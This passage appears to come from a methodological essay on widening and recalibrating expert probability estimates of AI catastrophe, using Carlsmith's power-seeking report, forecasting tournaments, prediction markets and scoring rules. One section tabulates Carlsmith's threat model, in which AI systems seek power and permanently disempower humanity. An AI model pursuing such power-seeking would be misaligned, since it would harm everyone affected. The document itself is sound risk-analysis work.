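The same panel's newer forecasts include another kind of interval that an analyst shouldn't widen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The two figures are for different speeds of progress, so "2% to 10%" is not a range around one estimate. Going from slow to rapid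 progress moves the median expert's forecast by 1.7 on the log-odds scale, while the worked example's widened range extends 4.4 to each side. To justify a range that wide, an expert would need to be unsure about much more than the speed of AI progress.

### One expert's own range

One of the few detailed estimates that comes with its author's own range is by Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on the danger that AI systems will seek power against human wishes. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened by 2070:

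| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
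| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for each step gives a probability of about 5%. High estimates for every step give about 40%. Low estimates give 1% in one copy of the report and 0.1% in a summary of it. Carlsmith attached no probability to this range, so treating it as a 90% range is an assumption.

Stretching each side of the range around 5% by a factor of 1.86 in log-odds raises the upper limit from 40% to 86%. The lower limit becomes 0.24% if it was originally 1%, and 0.003% if it was 0.1%. The discrepancy in the original lower limit therefore affects only the new lower limit, which matters little for most decisions.

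The range may not need widening at all. Setting every step to its high value at once is like the pessimistic method in the benzene example, which assumes that everything goes wrong together. If the six steps were independent and contributed equally to the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, combining their separate 90% limits would give a range about 2.4 times (the square root of six) as wide as a true 90% range, which is already more than the factor from physics. Carlsmith found that random sampling narrowed the range only "a bit", but added that sampling missed some of the correlations between steps. The range probably includes some allowance for overconfidence, though nobody can say how much.

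Carlsmith's central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, partly with mood, and by May 2022, about a year after the report first appeared, it had risen above 10%. The difference between 1% and 10% is 2.4 on the log-odds scale, as large as the half-width in the worked example. Carlsmith did not offer a narrow range, which would have been hard to defend when the best guess moved this much without decisive new evidence.

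Researchers who build quantitative models of AI misuse collect ranges more systematically. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every probability in a model, following a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses simulation to combine experts' uncertainty in nine models of cyberattacks. In almost all of them, the distribution of total risk widened as assumed AI capabilities increased, and no single input explained most of the uncertainty.

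An inflation factor suits these ranges because they describe what the experts themselves don't know. However, the ranges concern damage from cyberattacks, not the end of civilisation. And if the procedure does reduce overconfidence, a borrowed factor would widen them too much. An analyst would need to test the procedure on questions with known answers before deciding how much more to widen the ranges.

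### Do errors in log-odds behave like errors in measurement?

Widening the range this way assumes that experts misjudge log-odds in roughly the way physicists misjudge the mass of a particle. No record shows that they do. Shlyakhter made a similar assumption, and said so, when he moved from measured quantities to the logarithms of exposure variables in the benzene example. Unlike the probability of AI catastrophe, though, the amount of benzene in soil can be measured.

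The choice of scale is also partly a convention. Another common method converts each probability to the point on a normal curve that has that much probability below it. Widening a range of 0.1% to 10% by a factor of 1.86 on this scale gives 0.006% to 31%, compared with 0.013% to 46% on the log-odds scale. With a factor of 3.75, the lower limit is about 1 in 80 million, compared with 1 in 650,000. Both scales keep probabilities between 0 and 100%, and the error records give no reason to prefer one over the other.

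Stated probabilities can also be wrong for reasons that don't affect physical measurements. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction using odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. That is a shift of almost 14 in log-odds, about six times the half-width in the worked example, so even widening the range by the factor of 3.75 would not cover it. An employee of the institute, commenting under its announcement, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants much less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on them.

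The best reply to these doubts comes from the way evidence changes a probability. According to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs,

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If an expert overestimates this ratio by a factor of ten, the log-odds will be too high by 2.3, whether the expert started from 1% or 30%. The resulting error in the probability depends on the starting point. Errors about separate arguments add up on the log-odds scale, much as a physicist's errors about temperature and instrument calibration do.

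I find no comparable argument for the other scale, so this is a good reason to prefer log-odds. It doesn't determine how much to widen the range. The closest evidence on that is the small record of estimated accident rates, because the logarithm of a low rate is almost the same as its log-odds. The shuttle engineers' estimate was too low by about 0.4 on this scale, Rasmussen's estimate for reactors by about 1.6, and the NASA managers' by 7.3. A range with a half-width of 2.35 would have covered the first two errors, but it would have had to be widened by a factor of 3.1 to cover the third. Three cases, all known because of famous accidents, can't establish a factor, but they suggest that errors in small probabilities can be as large as the longer records from other fields would lead us to expect.

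### Very small probabilities and heavy tails

The method fails in a different way when the stated probability is extremely small. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the range around that figure ran from 10⁻⁴² to 10⁻³⁸, widening it by a factor of 3.75 would raise the upper limit only to about 10⁻³², which is still negligible.

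But the argument behind the number could be wrong, and the chance of that is much greater than 10⁻³². The same article cites a finding that as many as 1 in 100 life sciences papers may contain errors serious enough for retraction. If the safety argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument left, say, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total risk would be 1 in 100 million. Almost all of that risk would come from the possibility that the argument is flawed, which widening the stated range by any multiple would not account for.

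Student-t curves seem to allow for such failures, but for risks around 1% they change the mean less than one might expect. The table compares a normal curve and a Student-t curve that have the same 90% range. The Student-t curve has ν = 2, about the middle of the values Bailey found for the heavier-tailed fields.

| Factor | Mean with a normal curve | Mean with a Student-t curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
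| 1.86 | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| 3.75 | 21% | 16% |

A heavy-tailed Student-t curve with the same 90% range raises the mean for the original range but lowers it for both widened ones. The curve puts more probability both near the median and in the far tail. Once the range reaches close to 50% or higher, the extra probability in the tail adds little to the mean, because no probability can exceed 100%. On a plain logarithmic scale, which has no such ceiling, the same curve would have an infinite mean.

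For the collider, the mean depends heavily on the choice of curve. With the unwidened range of 10⁻⁴² to 10⁻³⁸, a Student-t curve with ν = 2 gives a mean of about 1 in 7,000, while a normal curve gives about 5 × 10⁻³⁹. The first figure is far too high for an experiment that repeats what cosmic rays have done for billions of years, and it comes entirely from the assumed tail. An analyst facing a tiny stated probability should instead estimate directly how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were.

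## Correcting a single probability that comes without a range

Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are a single number, such as the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for human extinction in the 2022 tournament. With no range to widen, an analyst who distrusts such an estimate has to change the number itself. One method applies a formula fitted to past forecasts, and another allows for the chance that the argument behind the number is wrong. The formula can raise or lower an estimate of AI catastrophe, depending on assumptions that can't be checked against any record. Allowing for a wrong argument hardly changes an estimate of several percent unless the argument is quite likely to be wrong.

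### Log-odds recalibration

Log-odds recalibration replaces a stated probability using a straight-line formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

An analyst finds a and b by choosing the values that make the outcomes of past forecasts most probable. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling.

Suppose that events a forecaster put at 10% happened 20% of the time, and events put at 90% happened 80% of the time. The forecaster was too confident in both directions, and the fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.63. If the events put at 90% had instead happened 95% of the time, both forecasts would have been too low, and the fit would give a = 0.78 and b = 0.99. The first correction turns a stated 1% into 5.2% and the second turns it into 2.3%, although neither record contains a forecast near 1%.

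When a is 0, a slope b below 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%. A slope of 0.7 turns 1% into 3.9%, and a slope of 0.5 turns it into 9%. That is reasonable for questions where yes and no are about equally common, but 50% is a strange starting point for a catastrophe that has never happened. To pull towards a base rate r instead, the analyst sets

a = (1 − b) × ln(r / (1 − r))

The table shows what happens to a stated 1%.

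| Pulled towards | b = 0.7 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.32% |

With a slope of 0.5, the same distrust of the forecaster can multiply the estimate by nine or divide it by three. A record of past forecasts gives base rates only for the kinds of events it includes, and no record includes human extinction.

### Why averaged forecasts often need the opposite correction

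A slope below 1 suits overconfident individuals, but averages of many forecasts often need a slope above 1. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from a project that recruited more than 2,000 people to predict international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They looked for the slope that gave the group's forecast the best (lowest) Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't.

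| Group forecast | Best slope | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Baron and colleagues give two reasons for making averaged forecasts more extreme. One is that random errors near the end of the probability scale are lopsided, which pulls the mean towards 50%. Forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10% are almost evenly spaced in log-odds, but their mean is 3.7%. Multiplying the log-odds of that mean by 1.41 brings it back to 1%. This correction assumes that the forecasts differ only because of noise. If each of the three forecasters were equally likely to be right, 3.7% would be the correct probability to bet on.

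The other reason applies to medians too. Forecasters know they are missing some of the evidence, so they stay closer to 50% than they would if they had all of it. If everyone says 60% but for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than that. Each forecaster can therefore be well calibrated even though the group's average is too close to 50%.

Other work supports making averages more extreme. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that a formula with one adjustable parameter beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts when tested on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows mathematically that when forecasters have different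 information, moving their combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

The slopes in the table are probably somewhat too high. Baron and colleagues left out a question on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, and stretching such a forecast always makes it worse. They also mention other sets of forecasts where the best slope was below 1, presumably because people's judgements were already much too extreme.

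The result also depends on the prior probability, meaning the probability before anyone considers the specific evidence. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the adjustment should, strictly speaking, move the average away from this prior. With a slope of 1.73, moving a group average of 1% away from 50% lowers it to 0.035%. Moving it away from a prior of 0.1% instead raises it to 5.2%, about 150 times the first result.

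The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by 2100. Pushing that away from 50% with the slope of 1.78 from the table gives 0.2%, while pulling it towards 50% with a slope of 0.7 gives 8%. The case for the higher slope is weaker here than in Baron's study, because the tournament's participants spent four months exchanging arguments and so had less private information left to pool.

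### What AI forecasting systems and markets add

Recent work on AI forecasting shows that a slope can help one system and hurt another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system from Bridgewater AIA Labs that combines several runs of a language model, each of which searches for news. The language models tended to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would have been right. Multiplying the log-odds by √3, about 1.73, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions drawn from prediction markets and public data. In hindsight, the best slope was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' medians. A correction fitted to a different set of questions improved the score less, to 0.1104.

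A year later the same lab tried √3 on a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the Brier score 1.7% worse on questions from May to July 2026. Lowering every probability by the same proportion improved the score by 1.2%, which suggests that the forecasts were too high overall rather than too close to 50%. A formula that uses only the final probability can't correct mistakes in the reasoning, but training another model to read that reasoning and reconcile the forecaster's answers to related questions improved the score by 9.3%.

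Some developers let the offset *a* vary with the kind of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one slope to all the questions but a separate offset to each of nine question sources. The paper warns that its calibration results may be optimistic, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the same question on other dates.

Prediction markets provide far more data. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents is roughly a forecast of 70%. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the recalibration formula to trades on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the slope ranged from 0.69 for weather contracts in their last hour to 1.83 for political contracts between two days and a month before closing. With an intercept of zero, the first slope would turn 1% into 4%, and the second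 would turn it into 0.02%. But Le used only prices between 5 and 95 cents, so applying the slopes to 1% extrapolates beyond the data.

### The shortage of data below 1%

Forecasts below 1% are hard to check because the events rarely happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a probability of 0.1% each, when the true figure is 0.5%. There is still a 61% chance that none of them will happen.

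The Brier score also gives very little weight to differences between probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Raising a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.000024 if the event happens. In *AIA Forecaster*, the largest gains from recalibration came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125, which is worse than the score of about 0.1 for one who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others. A slope chosen to minimise the Brier score therefore mostly reflects forecasts in the middle of the scale.

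Evidence from cheap market contracts is mixed on whether low probabilities should be lowered or raised. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, which suggests that such events happen less often than their prices imply. Weighting every contract equally reduces the loss to 6.3 cents, and grouping related contracts by event turns it into a gain of 4.1 cents. The direction of the correction therefore depends on how the analyst counts the cases, even with this much data.

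Researchers can get around the shortage by using simulated worlds, which they can replay. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a city-building game and asked 24 language models what would happen next, then ran the game 1,000 times from the same point to find out how often each event occurred. On 940 questions where the true probability was at most 5%, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Every model would have scored better on these questions by always answering 5%.

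This is weaker evidence for lowering small estimates than it seems. Lee and colleagues selected the questions by their true probability, and a forecaster who makes random errors tends to overestimate the chances of events selected for being rare. Recalibration instead requires knowing how often events happen when a forecaster says 1%. And 1,000 replays can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero, since nine times out of ten the event won't occur in any of them.

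The intercept is also distorted when a record is checked before its deadlines have passed, as with the expert panel's early results on AI progress. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows in a simulation that even perfect forecasts look too low until the deadline. Fitting the formula to such a record would therefore wrongly raise later forecasts.

### Adding the chance that the analysis is wrong

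The second correction does not need a record of the forecaster's past probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety report puts a risk at one in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. Then

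0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the total.

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

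To estimate the rate of such flaws, Ord and colleagues start from the retraction estimate above, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 papers. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate is probably higher. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. They conclude that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

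Small error rates add up in a long argument. Before an American particle collider opened in 2000, physicists calculated that the risk of it producing a form of matter that could consume the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

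These rates come from medicine and physics, and nobody has measured one for arguments about AI. An analyst can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed argument by finding a second, independent one for the same conclusion. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Two arguments that share an assumption offer much less protection.

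### The objection that the last term is a guess

The hardest number to defend is the risk if the argument is unsound, and the result depends heavily on it. In the example above, raising it from 1% to 10% increases the total from 11 to 101 in a million, and lowering it to 0.01% reduces the total to 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders we have very little idea what the value should be.

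They instead start from an acceptable risk and work backwards. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and anyone who calls the experiment safe should be able to argue for a figure that low. This method doesn't produce an estimate, but it shows that the original calculation assumes the risk from a flawed argument is zero by leaving it out.

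Still, a flaw in the argument need not make the event more likely. Five years after the American collider opened, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case relied too heavily on the Earth's survival, since nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The last term should therefore be the probability we would give the event without the argument, which may be far below the worst case. This probability serves much the same purpose as the base rate in recalibration, and it is just as hard to find for AI catastrophe.

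### High estimates and low ones

The table applies both corrections to four estimates. In the last two rows, the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed.

| Correction | 1 in a million | 1% | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.7, towards 50% | 63 in a million | 3.9% | 18% | 82% |
| Slope 0.7, towards 1% | 16 in a million | 1.0% | 5.1% | 54% |
| Slope 1.73, away from 50% | 1 in 25 billion | 0.035% | 2.2% | 98% |
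| 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw | 11 in a million | 1.0% | 9.99% | 89.9% |
| 30% chance of a flaw | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.3% | 63% |

Allowing for a flawed argument sets a minimum for the estimate. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, a stated risk of one in a trillion becomes about 10 in a million, while correcting it towards 50% with a slope of 0.7 raises it only to 4 in a billion. This minimum is irrelevant to most estimates of AI catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related point that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, in response to the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could be used to prohibit almost anything.

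A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is too low for arguments about AI, however, because they have much less support than those in particle physics. Suppose Carlsmith's six-step argument, which gives a risk of about 5%, had a 30% chance of being badly wrong. The total risk would be 3.8% if the risk in that case were 1%, and 9.5% if it were 20%. An analyst who can't choose between 1% and 20% can't say whether the original 5% is too high or too low.

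The formula also assumes that the stated number leaves out the chance of error. This is true of a calculation like the one for the collider, but a superforecaster's overall judgement probably already includes some doubt about the arguments on both sides. Applying the formula to that judgement would count the doubt twice.

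## Judging whether blanket widening destroys information

Multiplying every stated range of the same kind by one inflation factor treats good and bad work alike, and critics object that it throws away what the experts knew. Whether it does depends on what counts as information. A reader who knows the factor can recover the original range. If the experts were overconfident, the widened ranges are better forecasts, even when the factor is fairly inaccurate. But widening can reverse a decision, and then it matters a great deal whether the experts were overconfident.

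### Dividing the factor out

If an analyst publishes the widened range from the log-odds example, 0.013% to 46%, along with the factor of 1.86, a reader can reverse the steps and recover the expert's original range of 0.1% to 10%. Rounding has little effect on the result, because dividing by 1.86 also shrinks the rounding errors.

Shlyakhter's advice to state the factor separately came from a 1993 guide to measurement uncertainty by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The analyst applies the factor last, after working out the range by a standard method. Laboratories that follow the guide produce ordinary ranges in much the same way. They multiply a standard uncertainty by a number, usually between 2 and 3, and report the number they used.

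Widening every range by the same factor preserves some information, even if the analyst never reveals the factor. To average several measurements, researchers usually weight each one by 1 divided by its variance. Doubling every standard deviation divides every weight by four, so the average stays the same. Readers can also see which expert was least sure.

Other corrections are harder to undo. Cutting a range off at zero erases its lower limit, and an empirical prediction interval doesn't use the stated range. When experts add the factor themselves, as Shlyakhter often preferred, readers can recover the original range only if the experts publish both versions. If they don't, a second analyst may unknowingly widen the range again. Widening a range twice by 1.86 multiplies its width by 3.46, nearly the factor for population and energy projections.

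### Calibration and sharpness

A reversible correction isn't necessarily a good one. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish a forecast's calibration from its sharpness. Calibration is how well forecasts agree with outcomes, which coverage measures for ranges. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

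They illustrated this with 10,000 simulated forecasts. In each one, the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the weather, then drew an outcome around that number with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew the current state, while another ignored it and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. Their 90% ranges contained 90.0% and 90.7% of the outcomes, respectively, so checking coverage alone would not show that the second forecaster knew less. The difference appeared in the average widths of the ranges, which were 3.29 and 4.65.

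A third forecaster passed each task at random to one of three students. One always guessed too high, one always guessed too low, and one gave ranges that were too wide. Together their 90% ranges covered 89.5% of outcomes, even though every forecast had one of these flaws. Blanket widening can likewise give the right coverage overall while leaving some ranges too wide and others too narrow.

A scoring rule grades calibration and sharpness together. For ranges, a common one is the interval score:

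interval score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range)

U and L are the upper and lower limits, α is the intended share of misses, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the limits they believe.

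The continuous ranked probability score, which Kaack and colleagues used to test energy forecasts, grades a whole distribution:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term grows with the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so forecasters have no reason to hide their doubts. In the simulation, the average score was 0.56 for the forecaster who knew the current state, 0.61 for the one with three students and 0.78 for the one who used only the long-run distribution.

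### What too much and too little widening cost

Suppose experts state a standard deviation of 1, but their errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2, so the right widening factor is 2. The table gives the expected scores for several factors. Its last column shows how much worse each factor does than the right one on the logarithmic score, in bits, a unit of information. That score depends only on the probability density the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

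| Factor | Coverage of the 90% range | Interval score | CRPS | Logarithmic score, bits worse than the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 12.5 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 78% | 9.1 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 90% | 8.3 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 10.0 | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 13.2 | 1.31 | 0.46 |

An analyst can miss the best widening factor by a good margin and still improve the forecasts. Widening is better than leaving the ranges alone for any factor up to about 3.3 on the CRPS, 3.8 on the interval score and 7.1 on the logarithmic score. A factor of 4 is worse than no widening on the first two scores and much better on the third. The logarithmic score penalizes outcomes far outside the forecast more severely than the other two do, so someone who mainly fears surprises will accept more widening than someone who mainly wants narrow ranges.

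If the experts' ranges were already well calibrated, widening them only does harm. Widening a perfectly calibrated 90% range by a factor of 1.86 makes its interval score about 49% worse, and a factor of 3.75 triples the score.

Results from real forecasts are similar. Statisticians tried different factors on 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, where the stated uncertainty was the spread among five runs of a weather model. The best factor was 1.62 by the CRPS and 2.41 by the logarithmic score. For 90% ranges, the interval score was best at 1.72, although coverage didn't reach 90% until 2.11. These factors would have been the same if one multiplier had suited every forecast. In some cases the five runs were almost identical, so only a very large factor could have made those ranges wide enough.

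### Counting the loss in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Making a range k times as wide reduces its sharpness by log₂(k) bits, however wide it was originally. The loss is about 0.9 bits for a factor of 1.9 and 2 bits for a factor of 4.

The information lost by widening a range matters more when the range contained little to begin with. Suppose, by contrast, that a reader in 1961 knew the mass of the electron only to within 0.005 MeV either way. The recommended value narrowed this to 0.000007 MeV, a gain of log₂(0.005/0.000007) ≈ 9.5 bits. Losing one or two of those bits would still leave the reader far better informed than before.

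Estimates of catastrophe contain much less information to begin with. A reader who would believe any probability between 1 in a million and 50% starts with a range that spans 13.8 in log-odds. An expert's range of 0.1% to 10% spans 4.7, so it gives that reader only about 1.6 bits. Widening the expert's range by a factor of 1.86 leaves 0.7 bits. Widening it by a factor of 3.75 removes 1.9 bits, more than the range provided, and makes it wider than the reader's starting range. The widened limits then add nothing, though the expert's central estimate may still be useful.

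This calculation assumes the original range is accurate. In the example where errors are twice as large as stated, doubling the standard deviation reduces sharpness by one bit but improves the expected logarithmic score by 1.16 bits, because the lost sharpness was false precision.

### When a pass becomes a fail

A decision-maker may not care about average scores if the widened range gives the wrong answer to their question. Suppose a regulator allows a technology only if the upper end of a 90% range for the risk of disaster is below 1%. An expert's range is 0.01% to 0.3%, which passes easily. The table shows this range widened in log-odds by three factors from the earlier records: 1.46 from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 1.86 from physical measurements (u = 1), and 3.75 from population and energy projections (u = 3). The last two columns assume a normal curve on the log-odds scale.

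| Factor | 90% range | Chance that the risk is above 1% | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% to 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
| 1.46 | 0.005% to 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.17% |
| 1.86 | 0.002% to 1.3% | 6.5% | 0.32% |
| 3.75 | 0.0001% to 24% | 23% | 4.0% |

The technology fails with any widening factor above 1.71, so the regulator needs to know only whether the expert's ranges are likely to be too narrow by more than that. The tournament's record suggests they are not, but the other two records suggest they are.

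The result also depends on the test. If the regulator compares the mean risk with the limit, the technology passes with a factor of 1.86 and fails only with 3.75. A regulator that picks the test after seeing the results can get either answer, so it should choose both the test and the factor in advance.

Whether the widening destroyed information here or removed false confidence depends on how well calibrated the expert is. If 90% of this expert's ranges contain the truth, the reversal is a mistake that could block a useful technology. If the expert is as overconfident as physicists have been, the evidence never justified the pass. Either way, the median risk is still 0.05%, and nobody has found a new danger. A fail under the widened range means the expert hasn't shown that the risk is low enough, and the sensible response may be to collect more evidence rather than ban the technology.

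If a risk is low enough, even a widened range can stay below the regulator's limit. Had the original range been 0.0001% to 0.003%, widening it by a factor of 3.75 would have put the upper end at 0.3%, still well below the limit. RAMAS's *Why it's necessary*, a web page from a seller of uncertainty software, calls it a myth that a full accounting of uncertainty always leads to a vacuous conclusion. The seller has an obvious interest in this view, but the arithmetic supports it when the estimate is far from the limit.

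Widening can also change which of two risks looks worse. Suppose a second technology has a range of 0.2% to 0.5%, so its upper limit is higher than the first technology's 0.3%. After both ranges are widened by a factor of 1.86, the second technology's upper limit is 0.7% and the first's is 1.3%. This reversal is right if the second range is narrow because researchers know more about that technology. If it is narrow because its author was careless, widening both ranges by the same factor leaves the second too narrow and its upper limit too low.

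### Why people like narrow ranges

Readers prefer narrow ranges, which gives experts a reason to state them even when they know the ranges should be wider. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment from the pair's 1995 paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the true number was 159. About 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the true number.

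That preference can be reasonable, because a narrow range that just misses the truth can be more useful than an enormous one that contains it, unless the range was stated with very high confidence. If both estimates are meant as 90% ranges, the narrow one gets an interval score of 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 and the wide one gets 250, where lower is better. If they are meant as 95% ranges, each unit of miss adds 40 to the score instead of 20, so the narrow one gets 370 and the wide one still gets 250.

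Timing may also favour narrow ranges. Yaniv and Foster point out that readers reward a precise forecast immediately but can't reward an accurate one until the outcome is known. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests that wide ranges seem less informative at first but may look better in retrospect because they allow for so many outcomes. Nobody will have that hindsight about AI catastrophe when decisions have to be made, so little will offset the early reward for precision.

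In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster also measured how much widening ordinary people's ranges need. They asked 43 people for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. Only 43% of the ranges contained the answer. To reach 95%, the median participant needed ranges 17 times as wide, and nobody needed a factor of less than 5. If someone guesses that the United States has 200 to 260 million people, widening the range by a factor of 5 gives 80 to 380 million. A factor of 17 gives a lower limit below zero and an upper limit of 740 million. Yaniv and Foster call such ranges "extremely broad and thus uninformative".

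The factor of 17 is a poor guide to experts. With 42 questions, it depends on each person's third-largest error, so a couple of wild guesses can determine it. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been, which implies a factor of 2.5. It also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers, so factors derived from ranges may not apply to probabilities.

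Another result from the 1997 paper is more encouraging for blanket widening. People who were asked for 95% ranges didn't give significantly wider ones than people who answered as if chatting with a friend. But their errors tended to be larger where their ranges were wider, with an average correlation of 0.76 on logarithmic scales. Part of this must come from the units, since errors about a mountain's height in feet are bound to be larger than errors about the number of countries. Still, Yaniv and Foster suggest reading a range as a prediction of the size of the error rather than of how often the range will contain the true answer. Widening every range by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so it keeps their information about relative uncertainty and corrects only their coverage.

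An essay co-written by the philosopher Mandelkern argues that a narrow range may be a sensible compromise between accuracy and informativeness rather than a sign of overconfidence. This could well be true of casual guesses. But an analyst who needs a real 95% range still has to correct for ranges that contain the truth 43% of the time, whatever the reasons for giving them.

### The safety margin in the EU's code

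A numerical limit like the regulator's 1% is still mostly hypothetical for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for ruling out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the best practice among leading companies is to rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that a model must not reach without further safeguards. These companies' rules for judging all the risks together are often missing or implicit.

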